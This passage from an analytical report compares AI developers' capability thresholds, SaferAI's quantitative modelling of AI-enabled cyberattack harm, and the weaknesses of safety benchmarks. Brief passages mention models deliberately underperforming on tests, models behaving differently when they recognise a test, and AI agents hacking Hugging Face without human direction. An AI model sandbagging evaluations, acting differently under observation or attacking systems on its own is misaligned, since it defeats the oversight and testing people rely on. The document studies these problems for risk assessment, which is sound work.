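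The defender can add that triggering a threshold too late is worse than triggering it too early, because a late trigger may lead to deaths, while an early one costs the developer money and annoys its customers. This is a good argument for early thresholds when the safeguards impose little burden, but a weaker one when they obstruct useful work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder some legitimate users, including people trying to defend their own systems. To decide how much obstruction to accept, a developer needs at least a rough idea of the harm the safeguards prevent.

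### How much the wording decides

The Forum notes that companies set thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without defining how much that is. They also lack an agreed standard for a well-protected target. Two developers could therefore read the same results and reach different decisions. It is also difficult to translate one company's levels into another's.

The burden of proof for a capability threshold can matter as much as its definition. In February OpenAI could not rule out that its model had reached the High threshold, so it acted as though the model had. Anthropic acknowledged uncertainty about CB-2 but treated Mythos 5.1 as below it. If Anthropic had required itself to rule out CB-2 with confidence, the same evidence might have led to stricter safeguards.

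Developers could remove some of this freedom by fixing the calculation in advance. Irregular suggests running a model on tasks of increasing difficulty and recording the level at which its success rate falls to a chosen figure, such as 10%. Anyone who repeated the tests under the same conditions should get a similar answer. However, someone still has to choose that figure and decide which level of difficulty corresponds to a dangerous attack. The second decision depends on how test performance translates into risk, which the Forum lists among its open questions.

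The "then" half of the rule also needs interpretation. The Carnegie example requires safeguards that a determined user would reliably fail to get around. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore failed to refuse roughly one in twelve, although OpenAI has further protections in place beyond the model's refusals. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards as a whole sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group. An if-then rule requires a developer to make that judgement before release, but it doesn't guarantee that the judgement is sound.

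### When a developer rewrites its rule

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards that each would require, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

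MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the announcement, gives Anthropic's reasons for the new policy. The capability thresholds were less clear than the company had expected, regulation was moving slowly, and the safeguards for the highest levels were practically impossible for one company to achieve alone. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and external review of those reports.

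In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate. That is much weaker than the original promise, because a company is always free to pause. Competitors and the public were supposed to be able to rely on an if-then commitment even when a pause would be expensive.

Only one of Anthropic's reasons, the blurred thresholds, counts specifically against managing risk with capability thresholds. A company that had promised to keep expected deaths below a fixed number would face the same slow regulation and competitors, and it could rewrite that number just as easily. The Carnegie author anticipated part of this problem by proposing that regulators might eventually enforce if-then commitments, with the companies' voluntary commitments serving as a trial.

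OpenAI's rule has changed too. Under its 2023 framework, as the Carnegie primer quotes it, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could continue to develop only those that scored "high" or lower. By 2026 the test was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI released Astra, a model with Critical ability, on that basis. The newer wording gives outsiders less to check, though Astra might also have passed the older test, since that test took safeguards into account too.

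A small change in wording can also move a threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 originally focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3, a model instead had to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon to reach CB-2. Anthropic called this a clarification. In June, however, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and still placed the model below CB-2. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the older wording.

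Outsiders can make this comparison only because Anthropic publishes its thresholds and keeps a record of changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Some revision is reasonable while the science of testing is young, and a threshold that nobody could correct would also be dangerous. But a developer that revises its rules while a model is approaching a threshold should explain what the old rules would have required.

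Anthropic now gives less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to a model's overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of the tests, so Anthropic had to rely partly on judgement to conclude that the risk of catastrophe remained low.

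## The case for estimating expected harm

Developers that try to judge a model's overall risk, as Anthropic now does, need a way to estimate it. SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk, wants developers to estimate how much damage a model is likely to add each year and to base their decisions on that estimate. Murray and colleagues, who developed the method at SaferAI, want to be able to say, for example, that once a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, they are 90% confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year.

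### What a capability threshold leaves out

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to judge whether those safeguards are enough. Suppose a filter prevents 90% of the harm from misuse of a model. If the misuse would otherwise cause $10 million in harm a year, the remaining $1 million might be acceptable. If it would cause $10 billion, the same filter would leave $1 billion. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's introduction to its method, argues that nobody can tell whether safeguards are sufficient without first estimating the harm.

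Thresholds can also draw attention to the wrong attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) criticises companies for concentrating on rare feats, such as an AI system breaking into a fully updated network without human help. A far less capable model might still help thousands of petty criminals write better fraudulent emails. An estimate of total harm would include the resulting thefts, even though each would be small.

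A numerical prediction is also easier to prove wrong. Almost any later figure is consistent with a developer's claim that a model will "significantly" increase cybercrime. But if the developer predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay level, Murray and colleagues would see that as a reason to review the estimate.

Jackson and colleagues point out that a few companies have already put numbers in their frameworks. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to discover unknown flaws. OpenAI once proposed a threshold at a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks, but later removed it. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures are not estimates of expected harm because none comes with a numerical probability.

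Other researchers have begun to make such estimates. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI could help attackers develop worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. In biology, according to Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. He then estimated how much this would raise the chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist.

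### Attempts, successes and losses

SaferAI calculates the expected harm from one kind of attack by multiplying four quantities:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical case, 50 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year. Of these 1,000 attempts, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 50 successful attacks and $10 million in losses. If an AI model draws in ten more groups and lets every group attack 25 companies, the number of attempts rises to 1,500. If the model also raises the success rate to 8%, 120 attacks succeed and the losses come to $24 million.

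The model has added $14 million in harm. The extra attempts alone would have added $5 million, since 1,500 attempts at the old success rate would have cost $15 million. The higher success rate adds the other $9 million. Testing the model's hacking ability might have given some warning of the higher success rate, but could hardly have shown that ten more groups would take up the crime.

### Choosing scenarios and breaking them into parts

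SaferAI arrives at its figures in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmarks, that bear on each part.
5. Ask experts how each part would change as a model's score on the indicator rises.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, a way of calculating with ranges instead of single figures.

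A scenario combines an actor, a target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues take these from existing classifications where they can. For actors, they use a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, which runs from hobbyist hackers to the most capable state units. Their lists of actors, targets and methods yield 560 combinations, far too many to model. To narrow them down, they favour attacks that have been common and remove unrealistic pairings, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. They also look for scenarios in which they expect AI to help.

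They then divide the probability of success into stages. For cyberattacks, the stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. An attacker has to complete every stage in the model, so the probabilities multiply. In the invented case, a group might have a 25% chance of getting in, a 40% chance of then spreading through the network and a 50% chance of then locking the victim's files, which gives 5% overall. If AI raised the first figure to 32% and the second to 50%, the overall chance would rise to 8%, even with the third unchanged.

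It is hard to know how finely to divide an attack into stages. Narrow stages are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with benchmarks. But each division commits the modellers to a particular route, and a real attacker may take another. An expert who estimates only the overall chance that a state's hackers will get in can allow for routes that nobody has written down.

Next, the modellers estimate every quantity for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using crime statistics, incident reports and past cases, and a specialist reviews the result. Murray and colleagues tested one such reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but a reviewer can only catch errors that conflict with something he already knows.

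### What the experts estimate

Red-teaming, uplift studies and incident reports could all serve as indicators, but SaferAI uses benchmarks because rerunning them on each new model takes few resources. It looks for benchmarks that researchers respect, that resemble the stage in question and that current models are far from completing. It must also be able to rank the tasks by difficulty.

SaferAI asks experts to convert benchmark scores into crime figures because no formula can do so. It mainly asks how likely an attacker who uses a model is to complete a given stage of an attack, given the hardest task the model can solve. A model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. Each expert answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For the chance of getting into a network, an expert might say 26% for the easiest task and 45% for the hardest. The answers form a curve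 that the modellers can use to make an estimate for a model that nobody has built yet. The experts answer similar questions about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage.

The experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits as well as the best guess helps reduce overconfidence. The experts then meet to compare their reasons, and people with a strong record in forecasting question them. Afterwards everyone makes a second set of estimates, which the modellers combine.

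SaferAI spent $10,000 and eight weeks on a single scenario, so it also tried using language models as substitute experts. Each model receives a description of an imaginary specialist, such as someone companies hire to attack their networks and expose weaknesses. The model first identifies the skills a benchmark task requires, then gives an estimate and reviews it for overconfidence or underconfidence.

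In SaferAI's checks, the language models' estimates rose with the difficulty of the task and changed sensibly when the researchers altered the attacker's skill or the target's defences. The estimates closely matched those of only one of the two groups of human experts. Even agreement with both groups would not have shown that the experts or the models were right.

### From separate guesses to a range

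A Monte Carlo simulation preserves the uncertainty that would be lost by multiplying the best guesses into a single figure. In each round, a computer picks a value for each quantity from the range an expert considers plausible, then multiplies the values. After many rounds, the results show how often losses exceed any given sum. SaferAI takes all the values for a round from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with other experts'.

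A simplified version of the invented case shows the benefit. Suppose that with AI there will be either 1,000 or 2,000 attempts, and that either 4% or 12% of them will succeed, with equal odds in both cases. Each success still costs $200,000. The four combinations produce losses of $8 million, $16 million, $24 million and $48 million. The average is $24 million, as before, but there is a 25% chance that expected losses are twice that. A cautious developer might want to base its decision on the higher figure.

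### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, using two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles in which the solver attacks a system to find a hidden piece of text, and it measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. The researchers had examined more than 20 benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions.

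They compared attackers without AI with attackers who had unrestricted use of the best models of October 2025. At that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, and an OpenAI system had the best result on BountyBench, 12.5%. The table shows the direction of the change the language models estimated. Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving something away, and ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

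| Attacker | Target | Attack | Expected losses with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small or medium-sized business | Phishing, then a redirected invoice | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Organisation with sensitive data | Bought passwords, then blackmail | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small or medium-sized business | Phishing for passwords to sell | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Flood of traffic that shuts down a service | Higher |
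| Crime syndicate | Small business | Ransomware | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Large company | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading hacking institution | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading hacking institution | Large electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top state hacking unit | Defence contractor | Theft of secrets | Lower |

The amateur's phishing scheme had the largest increase. The reason given in the language models' output was that AI could already collect information about victims and write them personal messages. This fits Jackson and colleagues' complaint that companies' thresholds overlook ordinary attacks. No company in their comparison has a threshold for an amateur who steals invoice payments, although Meta's framework covers large-scale fraud.

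The two decreases look odd, since a skilled attacker could ignore a useless tool. The language models' explanation was that AI would hinder such attackers, but the decreases are partly a product of the method. Suppose an attack usually costs its victim $1 million but has a one in ten chance of costing $20 million. The average is $2.9 million. If a language model's estimate includes only the usual figure, the average drops to $1 million, although the attack hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues found that their language models often gave much narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages in this way.

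The researchers also modelled a hypothetical AI system that solves every task in both benchmarks. Expected losses were well above those for the AI of 2025, and the estimates were more uncertain in nearly every scenario. But two models that both solved every task would get the same estimate, even if one were far more dangerous.

### How far people and language models agreed

Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on a small business. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. An expert could have to make 50 sets of estimates in each round (five tasks for each of ten quantities), although the researchers skipped stages that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

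The language models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together, so the human experts expected a much larger increase in total losses than the language models did, in places more than ten times larger. If the same pattern holds in the other eight scenarios, their results are probably too low.

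The human estimates also have problems. One expert apparently overlooked the estimate without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as someone who doubted their own view might. Some did so consistently, but others hardly did.

Fewer than a quarter of the simulated results exceeded the human experts' average estimate, because a small number of very large losses had pulled the average up. A developer that looked at the median would therefore see a much smaller risk than one that looked at the average, from the same data.

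### What drove the increases

To find out what caused the increases, the researchers had to divide each one among the four quantities. A simple division depends on which quantity is assumed to change first. In the invented case, the extra attempts added $5 million and the higher success rate $9 million, but if the success rate had risen first, it would have added $6 million and the extra attempts $8 million. The researchers avoid this problem by comparing the logarithms of the quantities' growth factors. Attempts grew by a factor of 1.5 and the success rate by 1.6, so they account for 46% and 54% of the increase in either order.

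None of the four quantities dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, because the language models predicted that the risk of arrest and a lack of equipment would hold attackers back. Better-resourced attackers did not consistently gain more or less from AI than amateurs.

In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining extra control over a computer they have entered than at moving to other computers. AI at the level of late 2025 mostly helps with the first problem, so moving between computers becomes the greater obstacle. A business might respond by strengthening the barriers between its machines. A capability threshold would not have pointed to this response, because it doesn't represent how an attack moves from one stage to the next.

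### Bayesian networks

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each link shows how one event changes the probability of another. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a gang has a capable AI model. Its attacks succeed 8% of the time with the model and 5% without it, so the overall chance of success is 5.9% (0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 5%). Analysts can also work backwards from an outcome. If an attack succeeds, the chance that the gang had the model rises from 30% to 41%, because the case in which it has the model contributes 2.4 of the 5.9 percentage points.

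Jackson and colleagues recommend these networks for AI risk because they can combine benchmark results, threat reports and expert opinion, and researchers can update them as evidence arrives. They consider fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes, too rigid for this. They also rank Monte Carlo simulation lower, since it typically needs historical data to set the ranges. But SaferAI combines the two methods by running the simulation through the network, with ranges taken from its experts.

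Networks have helped people study other risks with few past accidents to learn from, such as ship collisions and cascading failures in industrial plants. Their main drawback is the number of estimates they require. If five yes-or-no conditions all affect an outcome, that outcome alone requires 32 probabilities. SaferAI therefore keeps its networks simple. Each stage either succeeds or fails, and its chance of success depends only on the benchmark score and on success at the previous stage. This is enough to calculate the overall chance of success, but not to do all the backward reasoning Jackson and colleagues have in mind.

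### What an attack costs the attacker

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) measure the resources an attacker needs instead of the chance of success. According to Murray and colleagues, the method starts with more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI and a set of representative attacks. Experts then identify the bottlenecks, defined as stages that use at least 10% of an attack's resources. Finally, the researchers measure how much AI reduces the resources those stages require.

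Suppose an attack costs $100,000: $50,000 to find a flaw, $40,000 to write the malicious software and $10,000 for several minor tasks. A model that makes finding the flaw 80% cheaper reduces the total to $60,000. If a typical victim pays $80,000, the attack now makes a profit instead of a loss. A model that made one of the minor tasks free would save less than $10,000, so the attack would still lose money, however impressive the model looked in a test.

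Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities to costs because probabilities apply to more kinds of danger and don't require converting time, money and knowledge into the same unit. They accept that costs may give a simpler measure of uplift and regard the two methods as complementary. Cost estimates are probably most useful for profit-seeking criminals, where they help explain why the number of attacks would grow. They would be less useful for a terrorist who has plenty of money but can't get an experiment to work.

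### Missing data, shared errors and missing scenarios

Even the estimates without AI rest on poor data. Many attacks go unreported and attackers rarely disclose failed attempts, so nobody knows how many attempts fail at each stage. Sources often give widely different values for the same figure. SaferAI responds with wider ranges and expert review, but these don't supply the missing data.

The four quantities also affect one another. If attacks succeed more often, crime becomes more profitable and more people attempt it. With this link, the small simulation above would always pair 2,000 attempts with the 12% success rate and 1,000 attempts with the 4% rate. Only the $8 million and $48 million outcomes would remain, and the average would rise from $24 million to $28 million. SaferAI misses this effect because it treats the quantities as independent. Its researchers reply that they could model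 such links, but that each one would require more expert estimates, and bad estimates might do more harm than leaving the link out.

If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, the estimates based on its score will be too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they included it.

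SaferAI also assumes that defences stay as they are and that attackers have unrestricted access to the model. Both assumptions could make the estimates too high. Companies that lose money will spend more on security, and AI can help them find flaws in their own software before criminals do. Murray and colleagues say they could account for safeguards by multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker gets around them, but they left this out because determined attackers still manage to do so. However, that probability may be the most important number for a decision about release, since safeguards are largely what the developer controls.

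Nine scenarios can't cover every attack, and methods based on past crimes favour familiar ones. Experts suggested to Murray and colleagues that an AI agent might one day attack self-driving cars with a worm that is itself an AI system. The researchers replied that new kinds of attack would probably account for only a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. In July 2026, less than a year later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without any human criminal behind them, an attack unlike any of the nine scenarios. This shows how quickly a list of scenarios can become out of date, though one incident doesn't show that new kinds of attack cause most of the damage.

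The present estimates would also be of limited help to a developer worried about a very large disaster, such as an attack on a national power grid, because the experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about the average loss, not about how bad the worst year could be. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

### Asking for the total directly

A critic who commented on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* proposed a much simpler method, which is to describe the new model to cybersecurity experts and ask them how much damage it will do in a year. The experts can take into account better defences, government intervention and a rush of new criminals, even if no formula includes these factors. They can also use everything known about the model, not just its benchmark scores. The critic thought that the scores of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, revealed little about its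 likely effects.

SaferAI's researchers answered that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. They cited a standard textbook on expert judgement, which refers to several studies in which narrow questions produced better estimates. They acknowledged that the studies are old and might not apply to AI. They also argued that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from, so it would be little help in deciding which defence to improve.

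The critic was not persuaded that agreement is an advantage. The critic argued that if experts agree on every small question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves. The researchers replied that experts may give different totals because each imagines a different attack. They conceded that they had not tested which method is more accurate, and said they would like to use both and compare the results.

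The critic makes a stronger case than SaferAI on accuracy, at least for cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other, but SaferAI's case on usefulness is stronger. If two experts put the yearly damage at $10 million and $1 billion, a developer learns only that they disagree. If they also estimate the four quantities, the developer may find that they differ mainly on the number of attackers and can look for evidence on that.

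### Precision without proof

An estimate of $24 million sounds more certain than the word "significant", even when it rests on nine people's guesses. A company could also choose favourable assumptions and present the resulting low figure as science. SaferAI's researchers accept that their numbers are very uncertain and advise against using them directly for decisions until someone has validated them. They consider the numbers suitable for comparing options, such as which defences to improve first. They argue that publishing exact figures lets other experts say which ones are wrong.

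Proponents point to nuclear power as a precedent. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. It drew fierce criticism, and the commission partly rejected it in 1979. But it had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults, not from the large failures that worried regulators. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with faults of that kind. Regulators later set numerical limits, including a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

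The comparison supports the claim that a flawed estimate can still be informative, but it gives less reason to expect estimates of AI risk to become as good as those for reactors. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, and valves don't adapt to better alarms the way criminals do.

SaferAI had not yet compared its estimates with real incidents when it published its introduction to the method. One of its models predicts that once AI can complete BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock data. Others could check this prediction, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. But AI models, criminals and defences are all changing at the same time, so it would be hard to prove what caused the increase.

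They therefore also propose publishing predictions before uplift studies and comparing them with the results. RAND has since published a study of this type, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also worked on SaferAI's cyber models. An uplift study can test estimates of how much AI improves an attacker's chances at a given stage, but not estimates of how many people will attempt the crime or how much harm each success will cause. SaferAI's experts disagreed most about those last two quantities.

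## The case that current tests are too weak to decide releases

SaferAI's estimates start from benchmark scores, and test results also decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Sceptics of current testing question whether these results are reliable. If a score is wrong, a developer that uses thresholds chooses the wrong safeguards, and a developer that estimates harm puts the wrong number into its calculation. In the earlier example, poor testing could cut an expert's estimate of an attacker's chance of getting into a network from 45% to 26%.

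Sceptics also object to how developers interpret their results. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, companies often publish scores that look strong in biology and hacking, then conclude, without explaining why, that the model isn't too dangerous. OpenAI's warning lines for GPT-6 Astra address part of this complaint by showing which scores would worry the company, but they don't show why a score just below the line should reassure anyone.

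### How a score goes wrong

A test lacks validity if it measures something other than the ability or behaviour it is named for. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes an example Anthropic gave in November 2026. Suppose a test measures safety by how often a model refuses questions about suicide and self-harm. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, but it would also turn away a person in crisis.

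Safety tests can still be weak when expert judgement replaces refusal counts. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' responses on mental health. Their agreement was only 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. If qualified people disagree this much about which responses are safe, averaging their ratings won't produce a sound measure of safety.

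Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain material from the test, so the model can answer partly from memory. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Both include practice questions, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 had seen the test questions. But practising on a benchmark can raise a model's score more than it improves the model's mathematical ability.

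Answers can also leak onto the web, where a model with a search tool may find them during the test. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. With the leaks removed, the model still solved eight of the 11 problems, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic had to rerun the problems to learn that the leaks had little effect.

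In tests of dangerous abilities, weak capability elicitation is a greater safety worry than contamination because it makes a model look less dangerous than it is, while contamination makes it look more dangerous. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail a task without tools often succeed with better support. It also cites METR's finding that, on some autonomous tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version.

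Good elicitation takes time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, assessed Astra before its release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with only four, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

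Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can behave differently in each, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Even an accurate result for a model may not apply to a larger system that contains it. For example, one agent might find a password and another might use it, although neither would complete the attack alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that testers who assess components separately can miss behaviour that emerges when the components work together, and that connecting a system to more powerful tools can change the risk. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that results become noisier as testers move from a single model to a system and then to several agents.

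OpenAI said that limited internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods revealed unwanted behaviour "that our existing deployment evaluations had not captured" (quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *openai shares some alignment problems*).

### What ten failures can prove

A valid test can still mislead if testers run it only a few times. Suppose a model tries to break into a simulated network ten times, independently, and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

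(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%. More runs lower the limit, but slowly.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even a 1% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying, because 300 runs at that rate would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But testing a long task 300 times is slow. Astra needed 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections, so testers who ran 300 attempts of that length one after another would need almost a year.

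The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the same faulty tool spoils every run, ten failures provide little more evidence than one. The limit applies only to that network and those tools, so a model that fails there might do better against another target.

### Three audits of benchmarks

The defects above could be isolated cases, so several groups have examined many benchmarks at once. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 210 safety benchmarks with established practice in safety engineering. It classified each benchmark by which risks it covers, how it expresses risk and how it connects to the real world.

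| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only for known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

In a pass/fail rate, a rude remark and instructions for making a poison can each count as one failure. Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity give a principled reason for their scale. Almost all the benchmarks acknowledge some uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. Few report a confidence interval, which would show how much chance might have affected a result.

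Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indicative. They also define safety broadly, so their sample includes many tests for bias and offensive language. Their percentages may therefore not hold for tests of dangerous abilities. For example, the complaint about single-turn exchanges doesn't apply to a test in which a model works for hours in a simulated network.

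Prandi and colleagues examined how well public benchmarks cover the severe risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, most of which large developers commonly report. Experts labelled 597 of the questions by the abilities and tendencies each tests. The researchers then compared three AI models' labels with the experts' and used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. They grouped the labels under four risks, using their own judgement because the Code doesn't specify which abilities belong to which risk.

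| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Even these low figures overstate the coverage. Only 31 questions directly test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the others counted under cyber offence concern a model's general tendency to help with illegal activity. Nearly all the questions under loss of control concern misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. No question tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or automate AI research.

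The share of questions is still a crude measure. MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions, makes up 59% of the collection. Adding Cybench's 40 hacking puzzles would raise the cyber share by only about 0.02 percentage points, although they test hacking far more directly than exam questions.

The study covers only public benchmarks. It leaves out developers' private tests, such as OpenAI's early-warning tests for biology, and confidential work by METR and Apollo Research, so it can't show that developers neglect cyber risk or loss of control. But it gives good reason to doubt that outsiders could use the best-known public benchmarks to check a developer's claims about those risks.

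*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well designers protect their benchmarks against misleading results. The team read the public documentation for 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could lead someone to a bad decision, along with 196 precautions. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. Precautions reduce the severity, the likelihood, or both.

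A benchmark can fail if developers can run it as often as they like and adjust their models until the score improves. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces its likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. BenchRisk converts the total points to a scale from 0 to 100 for each of five qualities, such as correctness and how easily users can understand the results.

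Most benchmarks score worst on longevity, or how long their results remain trustworthy. Six score zero, and only two score above 28. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scores 52, while the public version scores 9. Secrecy protects the private version, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions or repeating the test.

BenchRisk has weaknesses too. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. Three of the 26 benchmarks share an author with BenchRisk, including AILuminate, which has the best overall score. The scores reflect the precautions that benchmark designers took, not whether anyone made a bad decision because of a benchmark.

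### What a flawed test can still establish

None of the three audits concludes that developers should stop testing. Most of the defects weaken claims that a model is safe more than they weaken warnings that it is dangerous. For example, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system in a test, and weak elicitation or a small number of runs would not invalidate that result. If it had failed, better tools or another hundred attempts might have led to success.

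Contamination is the main exception, because a model can succeed by remembering an answer. Testers can reduce that problem by using new material, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench from recently disclosed flaws. Gray Swan instead keeps its questions private. It runs 17 benchmarks on new models and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

Testers can also fix some of the other defects. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a tool that makes tests more realistic, although models can still partly recognise the safety scenarios. Anthropic recommends testing long conversations because people often extract harmful information gradually. Ryan quotes its warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Anthropic also wants developers to check AI graders against human experts and report statistical uncertainty.

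A developer that ignored its test results would still have to decide whether to release the model, with little but intuition to guide it. Conrad Stosz, of the research organisation Transluce, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety. Alex Mallen, of Redwood Research, doubts that results reveal much outside the settings tested, but he thinks there is now strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. *Measurement Without Validity* similarly treats the psychiatrists' disagreement as a reason for a more careful definition of safety, "not withdrawal".

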